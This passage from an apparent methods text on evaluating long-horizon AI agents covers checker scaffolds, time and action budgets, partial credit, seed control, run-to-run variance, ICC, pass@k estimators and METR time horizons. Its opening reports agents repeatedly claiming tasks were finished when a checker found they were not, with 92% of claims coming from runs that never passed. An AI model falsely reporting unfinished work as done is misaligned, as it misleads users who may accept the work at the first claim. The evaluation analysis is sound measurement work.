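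The scaffold in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0 worked much like PushBench's gated controller. When an agent claimed to be finished, a checker tested the claim, and the run resumed if the claim was wrong. GPT-6 Astra made its first claim after a median of seven minutes and averaged 24 claims in the runs it never solved. Across all models, 92% of claims came from runs that never passed. The benchmark's solve rates probably overstate what the agents would achieve without a checker, because a user might accept the work at the first claim.

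### Ranking by time or by actions

The results after one hour depend on how many actions an agent needs and how long each action takes. Hunyuan hy4 solved tasks in a median of 58 actions, compared with 68 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But its actions took 141 seconds each on average, which allows about 25 in an hour and 77 in three. MiniMax M3 took only 23 seconds per action but needed a median of 218 actions to solve a task. A time limit therefore favours fast models, unlike a limit on actions, which favours models that need few actions regardless of their speed.

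Neither time nor the number of actions is a neutral measure. Agents spent between 48% and 76% of each run waiting for the model's reply, and that time depends partly on the provider's hardware and how busy it is, so a model could rise in the ranking if its provider bought faster machines. An action can be a single command or a long script that does the work of 50 commands.

Zhang and colleagues measure budgets in tokens, which do not depend on hardware speed or on how many agents work in parallel. Their rankings also changed with the budget. On four programming tasks, their own system trailed the best competitor at a quarter of the tokens and led at the full amount. However, a scaffold that resends a long conversation uses many tokens without doing more work. For the database task, it would make sense to limit actions and also record time and tokens, so that readers can see whether the agents'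 ranking depends on the measure.

### Pass or fail, or partial credit

The scores in both versions of Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench give credit for unfinished work. In the first version, the checker assigns each part k of a task a score rₖ between 0 and 1 and a weight wₖ. The total is the weighted average

R = Σwₖrₖ / Σwₖ.

Parts worth 1, 1, 0.5 and 0 with equal weights give R = 0.625, which a pass/fail rule would turn into zero.

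On the 30 tasks of the second version that involve rebuilding a program or other artifact, the average score was 0.22 under pass/fail scoring and 0.65 with partial credit. In the first version, ten of 17 models completed no task perfectly, so only partial credit could separate them. Kimi K2.6 did not reach 0.95 on any task but scored at least 0.75 on five. Partial credit can also show when an agent's score falls during a run. In 65 runs of the second version, the final score was more than 0.05 below the score at 30 or 60 minutes, most often in games and puzzles, where a bad move can undo earlier progress.

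But an average of 0.65 depends on how the researchers divided the tasks and how much credit they gave for the easy parts, so it does not mean that the agents did 65% of the work. *Mind2Act World* uses different scales of partial credit for different tasks, and its scores are meant for comparing systems on the same task, not one task with another. Partial credit is easier to interpret when a task consists of equal items, as in the database example, where a score of 0.6 at 100 records means 60 correct records.

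Pass/fail scores and partial credit measure different things. An agent that always stops after 60 correct records passes at 10, 25 and 50 records and fails at 100. With partial credit, it scores 1, 1, 1 and 0.6 at those lengths, and would score 0.3 at 200 records. The number of completed records shows the stopping point directly, because it stays at 60 whenever the evaluator requests more. An agent that runs out of budget at 60 records would produce the same scores, so the evaluator also needs to record how each run ended.

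## What seeds control and how much repeated runs differ

An agent may correct all 100 records in one run and stop after 60 in the next, even though the evaluator has changed nothing. The evaluator can control only some of the randomness behind such differences.

### Two kinds of seed

A program that needs random numbers usually generates them from a starting number called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. Agent evaluations use seeds for two purposes.

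The *environment seed* fixes the random content of an instance and the random behaviour of its environment. In the database task, it determines which customers the database contains, which postcodes are wrong and, if the address service sometimes fails, when it fails. The *sampling seed* is meant to fix the model's random choice of words. At each point in its reply, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software running it draws one at random according to those probabilities.

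What repeated runs can show depends on which seeds the evaluator changes:

| Environment seed | Sampling seed | What differences between the runs show |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Different | How much the agent varies on one instance |
| Different | Different | The agent's own variation and the differences between instances, mixed together |
| Same | Same | Whether anything escapes the control of both seeds |

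A report that mentions only "five seeds" leaves unclear what the seeds controlled. *cua-speedrun* changed the task seed between its five runs, but the model's wording could also vary from run to run.

In a length-controlled test, the same environment seed can produce different records at different lengths. If a program draws N records and then shuffles them, seed 7 may produce different first records at N = 10 and N = 100. Prefix-comparable tasks, in which the shorter list is the start of the longer one, avoid this. Random events during a run can also differ under the same seed. If the address service's failures come from a single random sequence, an agent that makes one extra call shifts every later failure. Tying each failure to a record number gives all agents the same failures.

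### Why identical settings can give different runs

*Temperature* controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At temperature 0, the model always takes the most probable token. In theory, two runs on the same instance should be identical at temperature 0, or at a higher temperature if they use the same sampling seed.

In practice, repeated runs often differ. Bjarnason and colleagues cite earlier work that traced the differences to rounding, hardware and the way servers group requests. Computers round the results of their calculations, so the order of additions can change the total. A computer that kept only four digits would calculate (1,000 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 1,000, but 1,000 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 1,001. A server that handles many users' requests in batches may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes.

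The effect on the probabilities is tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, it can reverse their order, and a model at temperature 0 then picks the other token. Setting a sampling seed doesn't prevent such changes, because it fixes the random number but not the probabilities. If the number falls very close to the border between two tokens' probability ranges, a tiny shift in that border can change which token is chosen.

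With hosted models, the evaluator may not know which machines did the work. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested ten open models through a service that forwards requests to other providers, and requests for MiniMax M2.5 went to 16 of them. Scores can also vary between runs when evaluators host the model themselves. Bjarnason and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B on their own servers at temperature 0, and its ten scores in one scaffold ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%.

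Setting the temperature to 0 can also change the performance that the evaluator wanted to measure. In one scaffold, the coding model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at temperature 0. Devstral 2, a larger coding model, showed no clear difference between the two settings (63.5% and 63.8%).

Some randomness comes from outside the model. A third of Khanal and colleagues' tasks required live web searches, whose results a seed can't control. Timing can also affect a run. In *cua-speedrun*, a faster connection to the desktop sometimes returned a screenshot before a dialog box had opened, and the agent then asked for another.

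Providers' limits can make results appear to depend on task length when they don't. In a trial run by Khanal and colleagues, three free models reached their daily request limit after the short tasks but before the long ones, which inflated their pass rates by up to 15%. Running the target lengths in random order would spread the effect of these limits more evenly across lengths.

### How one word changes a run

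A model generates each token based on all the text before it, so one different token changes the probabilities of everything that follows. Bjarnason and colleagues compared repeated runs token by token. For DeepSWE-preview in their own scaffold, the median first difference came at the fifth token at temperature 1 and at the 56th at temperature 0. Temperature 0 therefore delayed the first difference, but only slightly compared with the length of the runs.

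In one example, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 tried to repair the same fault in Django, a framework for building websites. Their first 93 tokens were identical. Then one run proposed to "search for" a piece of code and the other to "check" the source code. The first run searched a single file, while the other searched a whole directory. The first eventually inserted new code in the wrong place and broke the program. The other read more of the surrounding code and made a correct repair.

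A small difference between runs can decide the outcome, but often it does not. In *cua-speedrun*, GPT-6 Astra received full marks in all five runs of a task that required cleaning up a column of film titles. In one run, the agent filled the whole column with a single formula and needed two batches of actions. In another, it entered separate formulas for successive rows and needed seven batches.

### Paired seeds

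To compare two agents, an evaluator can give both the same environment seeds, so that neither gets easier instances by luck. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) describe such a protocol in *Belief-State Engine*. They tested a module that calculates how likely each hidden fact about the environment is and shows the language model only those probabilities. In one environment, the agent must open one of two doors. It gains 10 points for the right door and loses 100 for the wrong one. It can listen first for a clue that is right 85% of the time, but loses one point for doing so.

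Chattopadhayay and Halder planned to test every method on the same 300 environment seeds in each environment. Each seed fixed the hidden facts, the errors in the clues and any other randomness. Methods that used a language model would run each episode with three sampling seeds, for a total of 900 runs per method in each environment. This would have required about 100,000 calls to a paid model, which was too expensive, so they used 40 environment seeds in the main comparison and 25 in tests of individual components, with one sampling seed each.

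Even the reduced version shows the effect of pairing agents on the same seeds. An agent that saw only the latest clue and one that kept notes in ordinary language both opened a door on their first turn in all 40 episodes. They followed the same strategy on the same clues, so they got the same score, 32 correct choices. With separate seeds, chance alone would have produced a difference between them with a standard deviation of about eight percentage points. The agent with the new module listened more often and chose correctly in 38 episodes.

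But with only one sampling seed, the evaluator cannot tell why that agent failed in the other two. The clues may have been misleading, or the agent might have succeeded on the same clues in another run.

The benefit of pairing depends on how far the agents find the same instances hard:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

If the pass rates of two agents each have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points across databases, with a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference between their mean pass rates is 6 points when both agents are tested on the same nine databases and 14 points when each is tested on a separate nine. Using the same sampling seed for different models doesn't reduce the error in this way, because the same random number picks different words when the models give those words different probabilities.

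### How much the results varied

Bjarnason and colleagues tested three models in two scaffolds at two temperatures. They ran each of these 12 configurations ten times on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which agents fix reported faults in real software, for a total of 60,000 runs. The gap between the best and worst of the ten scores was 2.2 points in the most stable configuration and 6.0 in the least stable. A published gain of two or three points based on single runs could therefore be due to chance.

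The median standard deviation of a configuration's ten scores was 1.5 points. It is this small only because each score averages over 500 tasks. Random variation in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so an agent equally variable on each task would have a standard deviation of 1.5 × √(500/9), or about 11 points, on nine tasks.

*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* measured something more basic, which was whether the agent finished at all. A coding agent had to find and operate specialised scientific models and submit an answer within 5, 10 or 20 minutes. The study varied the model, the time limit, the information in the instruction and two other settings, giving 432 configurations per task. It ran each configuration five times. Overall, 42% finished in some runs but not in others, with large differences between tasks:

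| Task | Runs that finished | Configurations with mixed results | Tool calls per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomy questions | 95% | 18% | 24 |
| Finding gene promoters in DNA | 89% | 36% | 24 |
| Estimating galaxies' redshift | 76% | 40% | 38 |
| Predicting the folding of RNA | 62% | 72% | 45 |

Finished runs also differed in their scores. On three of the tasks, 54% of the variance in scores came from differences between repeated runs of the same configuration, even after the study excluded runs that did no better than a trivial answer.

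*cua-speedrun* found far less variation. GPT-6 Astra received full marks in all five runs on 42 of 50 desktop tasks, in four runs on two tasks, and in no runs on the other six. Both single-run failures occurred in the same run, which scored 87.6%, while the other four runs each scored 91.6%. With the faster connection, the number of tasks with identical scores in all five runs fell from 48 to 45. Timing may have caused this, but the difference is too small to be sure.

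These tasks were short, at about six batches of actions each, and nearly every task was one the agent either could or could not solve, so repeated runs had little room to differ. The result is therefore consistent with the larger variation on SWE-bench Verified, where weaker agents solved many tasks only some of the time.

### Intraclass correlation

The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) separates differences between instances from differences between runs of the same instance:

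ICC = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²).

Here σ_b² is the variance of the instances' true success rates, and σ_w² is the variance between runs of the same instance, averaged over instances. The ICC is 1 when some instances always succeed and the rest always fail, and 0 when all instances are equally hard and runs differ only by chance.

For example, the invented agent from the first section had three runs on each of nine databases with 50 faulty records. For a database with pass rate q, the estimated variance between the three runs is (3/2) × q(1 − q).

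| Databases | Successes in three runs | Pass rate | Variance between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average of the last column over the nine databases is σ_w² = 0.148. The variance of the nine pass rates is 0.167, but part of this is luck, because each rate comes from only three runs. Subtracting σ_w²/3 = 0.049 leaves σ_b² = 0.117. The ICC is then 0.117/(0.117 + 0.148) = 0.44. So 44% of the variance in single results comes from differences between databases, and 56% from differences between runs on the same database. This estimate is rough because there are so few databases and runs. The same calculation for GPT-6 Astra's full marks in *cua-speedrun* gives an ICC of about 0.93.

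In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) proposed reporting the ICC alongside accuracy. They ran GPT-4o and GPT-5 64 times on each of 165 questions from GAIA, and several models 64 times on each of 50 random questions from the 824 in FRAMES. Both benchmarks require research and reasoning. Their formula omits the subtraction, which makes the ICC too high when there are few runs. In the database example, their formula would give 0.53 instead of 0.44. In their data, GPT-5's ICC on the easiest GAIA questions was 0.797 when calculated from two runs and 0.774 from 64. The omitted subtraction accounts for this difference almost exactly.

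The ICC also depends on the choice of instances, so it does not measure only an agent's consistency. On FRAMES, GPT-5 answered 77% of questions correctly and GPT-4o 64%, both with web search, but GPT-5 had the lower ICC (0.50 compared with 0.74). GPT-5's answers varied more between runs, with a σ_w² of 0.089 compared with 0.063 for GPT-4o. That difference alone would have lowered the ICC to 0.66. The rest of the drop came from σ_b², which was about half as large for GPT-5 (0.088 compared with 0.174) because it did fairly well on more of the questions. Mustahsan and colleagues argue that a gain in accuracy is trustworthy only if the ICC rises too, but under that rule an agent can lose credit for doing well on questions that used to be hard.

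Two ICCs are comparable only if they group the runs in the same way. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* reports an ICC of 0.46, the complement of the 54% above. This ICC compares configurations working on the same task, so it can't be compared with one that compares tasks.

### pass@k and pass^k

Users may care more about what happens over several attempts than about the average run. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, which matters if a checker can pick out the good result. *pass^k* is the chance that all k runs succeed, which matters if every run has consequences.

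If an instance has a true success rate p and its runs are independent, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k is pᵏ. The evaluator does not know p, and using the observed success rate in its place biases the estimates. Suppose p is 0.5 and the evaluator makes five runs. The true pass^2 is 0.25, but the square of the observed rate averages 0.30, because a lucky set of runs raises the square more than an equally unlucky set lowers it.

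The estimators that Bjarnason and colleagues use avoid this bias. With c successes in m runs,

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. The formula for pass^k counts all possible sets of k runs and gives the share that contain only successes. Each set has a chance of pᵏ of containing only successes, so over many evaluations the share also averages pᵏ. The formula for pass@k does the same with sets that contain only failures, and subtracts their share from one.

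For three successes in five runs, there are ten ways to choose two runs. Three of these pairs contain only successes, so pass^2 is 3/10. One pair contains only failures, so pass@2 is 9/10. The full results are:

| k | pass@k | pass^k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 |

An estimate from five runs of one instance is crude, so the ones and zeros do not mean that success in three runs is certain or that four successes in a row are impossible. Unbiased means only that the errors cancel out on average, so the estimators are more useful when the evaluator averages them over many instances. They require at least k runs per instance.

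The evaluator should calculate pass@5 and pass^5 for each instance before averaging. If an agent always succeeds on half of the databases and always fails on the rest, both measures are 50%. If it succeeds half the time on every database, pass@5 is 97% and pass^5 is 3%. The success rate over all runs is 50% in both cases.

Real agents usually fall in between. DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the SWE-bench tasks per attempt in one scaffold, with a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If every task had been equally hard, those last two figures would have been 88% and 0.5%, so the tasks differed widely in difficulty. Even so, the agent could solve more than a third of the tasks in some of five runs but not all. In *cua-speedrun*, GPT-6 Astra's share of tasks with full marks rose only from 87.2% for one run to 88.0% for the best of five.

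### Whether runs differ more on longer tasks

Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer runs to vary more because an early difference has more steps in which to grow. This is plausible for the path an agent takes, but they did not compare tasks of different lengths. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, the RNA task needed the most tool calls and had the most mixed results. But it also had the lowest completion rate, which alone could explain the mixed results.

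A pass/fail result with success rate p has variance p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 50%. Two runs of the same instance disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). For an agent that gets each record right with probability 0.99, independently and without repairs, this gives:

| Target length | Success rate | Chance that two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 17% |
| 69 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 37% | 46% |
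| 200 | 13% | 23% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 1% |

The agent is equally reliable at every record, but its runs seem to become less consistent as the task grows to 69 records and more consistent after that. A rise in disagreement between runs may therefore only mean that the success rate has fallen towards 50%.

This affects the main study of the question, in which Khanal and colleagues sorted 396 tasks into four groups by how long they estimated a person would take: up to 5 minutes, 5 to 30 minutes, 30 minutes to two hours, and longer. The tasks involved programming, web research and document processing. Ten models each attempted every task three times in each of two scaffolds, which gave 23,392 completed runs.

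Khanal and colleagues' *variance amplification factor* is the variance of pass rates across tasks in the two longer groups, divided by that in the two shorter groups. A value above 1 is meant to show that longer tasks make results less predictable. The factor was at least 2.37 for the four strongest models and at most 1.26 for the other six. They call high amplification a sign of capability, because a model that nearly always fails has little variance to amplify.

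The pass rates alone predict these values fairly well. In this table, the last column is p(1 − p) for the longer tasks divided by p(1 − p) for the shorter ones:

| Model | Pass rate, shorter tasks | Pass rate, longer tasks | Reported factor | Factor from pass rates alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 83.2% | 2.60 | 2.44 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 93.3% | 83.2% | 2.49 | 2.24 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 94.4% | 81.8% | 2.48 | 2.82 |
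| GLM-4.5 Air | 90.7% | 72.7% | 2.37 | 2.35 |
| Qwen3 32B | 72.7% | 48.8% | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| Mistral 24B | 63.0% | 59.9% | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.1% | 44.6% | 0.98 | 1.01 |
| Qwen3 30B | 62.8% | 26.6% | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Mistral Nemo | 31.8% | 13.8% | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2% | 4.9% | 0.26 | 0.31 |

All ten values in the last column lie within the 95% intervals that Khanal and colleagues give for the reported factor. Variance rose for the strong models because their pass rates fell from above 90% towards 50%, and it shrank for the weakest because theirs fell from below 50% towards zero. The factor therefore adds little information beyond the two pass rates, and the advice to prefer models with a high factor is mostly advice to prefer models that do very well on short tasks.

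Another problem with the definition is that Khanal and colleagues interpret the factor as measuring differences between runs but calculate it from differences between tasks. An agent that always solves the same half of the tasks and fails the rest has the largest possible variance by this definition, even though its results are the same in every run.

The GAIA results are a better test because 64 runs per question let us separate the two kinds of variance. GAIA's level 1 questions need up to about five steps, level 2 questions need five to ten, and level 3 questions can need any number. The chances of disagreement below follow from the variances and ICCs that Mustahsan and colleagues report.

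| Model | Measure | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Success rate | 23% | 23% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | Chance that two runs disagree | 16% | 12% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | Success rate | 62% | 54% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | Chance that two runs disagree | 11% | 13% | 19% |

GPT-4o's runs agreed more often on the longer questions because the model nearly always failed them. GPT-5's runs agreed less often on the longer questions, and its average success rate alone does not explain why. That rate stayed close enough to 50% that the highest possible disagreement hardly changed, from 47% on Level 1 to 49% on Level 3. GPT-5 must have had more questions on Level 3 than on Level 1 that it answered correctly in only some runs.

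That still does not show an effect of length. Level 3 has only 26 questions, and they differ from the others in more than the number of steps. Mustahsan and colleagues also counted any run over 120 seconds as a failure, so a question that takes about that long would pass or fail depending on the speed of the run.

Even with a perfectly controlled task, pass/fail results cannot show whether an agent becomes less consistent on longer tasks independently of its success rate. For any one instance, the success rate determines how often two runs disagree. If runs disagree more on longer tasks, that means only that more of the long instances have success rates near 50%.

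The number of correct records contains more information. If errors are independent and the agent gets 99% of records right, the share of correct records should have a standard deviation of 3.1 percentage points between runs of the same ten-record database, but only 1.0 point at 100 records, because errors average out over a longer list. If repeated runs of one 100-record database instead have a standard deviation of eight points, the errors must come in clusters. For example, the agent may misread the address format in some runs or stop early in others, and the logs can show which happened.

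## Choosing the lengths, the instances and the number of repeats

An evaluator who can afford 50 runs at one target length can run the agent once on each of 50 databases, or five times on each of ten. Using 50 databases gives a much more precise average.

### The variance of a cell's average

A run scores 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. We can write this score as μ + b + e, where μ is the agent's average success rate over all the databases the evaluator could have drawn at this length. The term b is the agent's success rate on this database minus μ, and e is the effect of chance in this run. The variance of b is B, and the variance of e, averaged over databases, is W. These are the σ_b² and σ_w² of the intraclass correlation.

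Averaging r runs on one database divides the variance of e by r but leaves b unchanged, because b is the same in all of them. The average for one database therefore has variance B + W/r. Averaging over m independently drawn databases divides this by m:

Var(cell average) = (B + W/r) / m.

Take an agent that succeeds half the time, with B = 0.15 and W = 0.10. (For pass/fail results the two always add up to p(1 − p), here 0.25.) These are four ways to use 50 runs:

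| Instances | Runs per instance | Standard error in points |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 7.1 |
| 25 | 2 | 8.9 |
| 10 | 5 | 13.0 |
| 5 | 10 | 17.9 |

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, so it is roughly ±14 points with 50 databases and ±26 with ten. Even unlimited runs on the same ten databases would reduce the standard error only to 12.2 points, because those ten may be unusually easy or hard.

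With a fixed total of n runs, the variance is (rB + W)/n, which grows with r unless B is zero. So if new instances cost nothing, running each one once gives the most precise average. Running each instance r times multiplies the variance by 1 + (r − 1) × ICC compared with running n separate instances once each. In the example, the ICC is 0.6, so the factor for five runs per instance is 3.4, and 50 runs on ten databases measure the average about as precisely as 15 runs on 15 databases.

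The example grid has nine databases, with three runs on each. At 50 records, the invented agent had an estimated B of 0.117 and W of 0.148, which gives a standard error of 13.6 points. Running the agent once on each of 27 databases would reduce the standard error to 9.9 points, and a program can generate the extra 18 databases with almost no effort.

### When repeats are worth it

Many agent tasks are much harder to produce than a database with wrong postcodes. Someone has to write the task, build its environment and test the checker. If a new instance costs as much as k runs, the variance for a given total cost is lowest when

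r = √(kW/B).

With the same B and W as before, two runs per instance is best if an instance costs as much as six runs, and four is best if it costs as much as 24. When no more instances are available, only repeats can reduce the error, but they cannot reduce it below √(B/m).

Repeats also help when the evaluator cares only about a fixed set of tasks, as when a company wants to know how well an agent handles its own ten databases. The differences between those databases are then part of what is being measured, so they add no error and the variance is W/(mr). The same five runs on each database now give a standard error of 4.5 points instead of 13.0, but the smaller figure applies only to those ten databases. The run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points on SWE-bench Verified likewise applies only to that benchmark's 500 tasks.

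Measuring reliability itself requires repeats, because single runs give only the sum of B and W. Two runs per database are enough to estimate W, which is half the share of databases on which the two runs disagree. If W is 0.10, they would disagree on about 20% of databases.

An evaluator who wants both a precise average and some information about reliability can run every database once and repeat only some of them. The evaluator should choose those at random in advance, because rerunning only the failures and counting the new successes would inflate the score.

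### Instances that resemble each other

The formula assumes that the instances are independent draws, but benchmarks often contain groups of similar tasks. An agent that can solve one task in such a group can probably solve the others. Suppose that the B of 0.15 consists of a variance of 0.10 between groups and 0.05 between tasks in the same group. Fifty tasks from ten groups of five, with one run each, then have a variance of

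0.10/10 + 0.05/50 + 0.10/50 = 0.013.

The standard error is 11.4 points instead of 7.1. Most of it comes from having only ten groups, so adding more tasks to each group would reduce it only slightly. All the databases in the example come from one program and use one address service, so they form a single group. An agent's score on them is evidence only about databases of that kind, however many it attempts.

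Evaluators can estimate the error without a formula by using the *bootstrap*, which simulates repeating the whole evaluation. For the cell at 50 records, a computer draws nine databases at random from the original nine, allowing repeats. For each database drawn, it draws three times from that database's three runs, again allowing repeats. It then averages all 27 results. It repeats this process thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the averages is the 95% interval.

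For the invented agent, these averages have a standard deviation of about 14 points. Drawing 27 runs from a single pool instead, regardless of database, would give 9.6 points, which is about a third too small. When the same databases appear at several target lengths, as in prefix-comparable tasks, each draw of a database should include its runs at all those lengths. An unusually easy database raises the success rate at every length, and drawing separately for each length would lose this correlation.

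### Two agents on the same instances

Giving two agents the same databases removes part of the error in a comparison, as the previous section showed for nine databases. With repeats, if both agents have the same B and W and their success rates across databases have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the difference between their averages is

[2B(1 − ρ) + 2W/r] / m.

With separate databases, ρ is zero. These are the standard errors of the difference, in points, with B = 0.15 and W = 0.10:

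| Runs for each agent | Separate databases | Shared databases, ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 databases, one run each | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| 10 databases, five runs each | 18.4 | 10.0 |

Testing two agents on the same databases reduces the contribution of B but not of W, so repeats are more useful for comparing two agents than for measuring one. But 50 databases still give a more precise result than ten.

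METR made a paired comparison of this kind when it moved its evaluations to different software (*Time Horizon 1.1*, January 2026). OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of 94 minutes in the old software (95% interval 49 to 171) and 78 minutes in the new (39 to 150). The intervals largely overlap, but they include the uncertainty from sampling a new set of tasks, and METR used the same tasks in both. When it compared the scores task by task, o3 and GPT-4o both did significantly better in the old software.

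The same formula shows how many databases a comparison needs. Suppose the evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of ten points at the usual 5% significance level. An observed gap is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For 80% of observed gaps to exceed that threshold, the true gap has to be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 standard errors in total. The standard error can therefore be at most 10/2.8, or about 3.6 points.

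With shared databases and one run each, the variance is (0.06 + 0.20)/m, so the evaluator needs about 204 databases. Running each database three times reduces this to about 100 databases but raises the runs per agent from 204 to 300. With separate databases and single runs, each agent would need 392 databases. Detecting a gap of five points would take four times as many databases in every case.

By the same calculation, nine shared databases with three runs each give a standard error of 11.9 points, so one cell of the example grid would reliably detect only gaps of about 33 points or more. The true minimum is somewhat higher because the factor of 2.8 is too small for a sample of nine.

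### Where to place the lengths

How much an evaluator learns from a run also depends on its target length. If the agent always succeeds or always fails at a given length, the results show only that its error rate is below or above some limit.

Suppose the hazard is a constant h per step, so that an agent can be expected to make x = hn errors over n steps and succeeds with probability e⁻ˣ. If the hazard were 1% higher, the success rate would fall by about 1% of xe⁻ˣ. The larger this change is compared with the random variation in a single result, whose variance is e⁻ˣ(1 − e⁻ˣ), the more precisely a run measures the hazard. Squaring xe⁻ˣ and dividing by the variance gives the information in one run:

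information = x² / (eˣ − 1).

The number of runs needed for a given precision is inversely proportional to this quantity. The table shows how many runs it takes to estimate the hazard with a standard error equal to a quarter of the hazard's value. The lengths are for an agent that gets 99% of records right.

| Success rate | Expected errors | Target length | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.05 | 5 | 320 |
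| 90% | 0.11 | 10 | 160 |
| 80% | 0.22 | 22 | 80 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 69 | 33 |
| 20% | 1.61 | 160 | 25 |
| 5% | 3.00 | 298 | 34 |
| 1% | 4.61 | 458 | 75 |

Each run provides the most information when the success rate is about 20%, and about 13 times less at 95%. Any success rate between 5% and 50% requires at most 1.4 times the minimum number of runs, so an evaluator doesn't have to hit 20% exactly. These counts assume that all databases are equally hard. If they are not, the evaluator needs more runs, on different databases.

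If two agents get 99.0% and 99.5% of steps right, the gap between their success rates in percentage points is largest at 138 steps, where the better agent succeeds half the time. But results vary less when success is rarer, so the gap is largest relative to its standard error at about 200 steps. Testing at 200 steps instead of 138 would need only about 8% fewer runs.

A long run gives more information if the logs show where the first error occurred. The amount of information is then 1 − e⁻ˣ, the chance that the run contains an error. Knowing where the first error occurred makes almost no difference for tasks with a 95% success rate, but at 1% success it gives nearly five times as much information as the final result alone. Pass/fail scoring records a failure at record 20 and a failure at record 400 as the same result, although they suggest very different error rates.

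All of this assumes that the hazard is constant, and checking that requires results from more than one length. For example, an agent that succeeds about 37% of the time at 100 records may have a 1% chance of error at every record, or it may make no errors in the first 50 records and have a 2% chance of error at each one after that. Its success rate at 50 records would be 61% in the first case and 100% in the second, so testing at that length too is enough to tell the two cases apart.

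Evaluators also need several lengths to compare agents of different ability. At a length where one agent succeeds 20% of the time, an agent with five times its hazard almost never succeeds, and an agent with a fifth of its hazard succeeds 72% of the time.

The best lengths depend on the error rate, which the evaluator does not yet know, so it makes sense to start with a small pilot. Suppose an agent succeeds in three of nine pilot runs at 100 records, each on a different database. The 95% interval for its success rate is about 12% to 65%. If the hazard is constant, its 50% horizon could be anywhere from 33 to 161 records, with a best estimate of 63. Main runs at 30, 60, 120 and 240 records would span that range. If the best estimate is right, the agent will succeed in about 72%, 52%, 27% and 7% of runs at those lengths, respectively.

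Zhao doubled the lengths after pilot runs with gpt-oss-20b, which avoided a wasted experiment, and then used new instances for the main runs. An evaluator who picks lengths because their pilot results looked interesting, and then includes those results in the final analysis, risks mistaking luck for an effect of length. Pilot runs with repeats also give rough values of B and W for the power calculation.

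### METR's time-horizon suite

METR's task suite illustrates these calculations when instances are expensive and the evaluator cannot set their length directly. Usually about four skilled people attempt each task, and its length is the geometric mean of their successful times. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no valid times for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

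METR then fits a logistic curve to each agent's results, using the logarithm of the human time t. The formula can be written as

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the agent's 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. With h = 60 minutes and β = 1, the agent succeeds at 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. With β = 2, its 80% horizon is 30 minutes instead of 15. Whether this is the right shape is a separate dispute. If it is, the most informative tasks for locating h are those at the 50% horizon itself, rather than those with 20% success.

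The suite has 228 tasks in about 80 families, each with one to 20 similar tasks. METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of nine counts as much as three unrelated tasks. To calculate an interval, it draws families at random, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks, and refits the curve to each sample. This is the bootstrap described above with one more level.

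METR has each model attempt each task about six to eight times, but many of these repeats add little information. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of runs by one model on one task were unanimous, meaning that all runs succeeded or all failed. Many sets would be expected to be unanimous because the task is far too easy or too hard for the model, but if a model's chance of success depended only on how long the task takes humans, only about 60% would be unanimous. Their statistical model therefore gives less weight to repeated runs of the same task than to the same number of independent results.

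### What more long tasks did for the intervals

In January 2026, METR released version 1.1 of the suite, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. For Claude Opus 4.5, the estimated horizon changed only from 289 to 320 minutes, but the 95% interval narrowed from 110–1,268 minutes to 170–729, or by about 40% on a logarithmic scale. If the error came entirely from the number of long tasks, having 2.2 times as many would have narrowed the interval by about a third, which is roughly in line with the actual change. METR also corrected or removed some faulty tasks, which may have helped.

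The new suite changed some estimates much more. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, and the horizon of an early version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR attributes such changes mainly to the different tasks and to chance in the runs. It thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which also made the measured trend since 2023 steeper.

By February 2026, even the larger suite could no longer measure the most capable models precisely. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that the interval is wide because the suite has few very long tasks and the model succeeded on many of them. Of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least once and four reliably.

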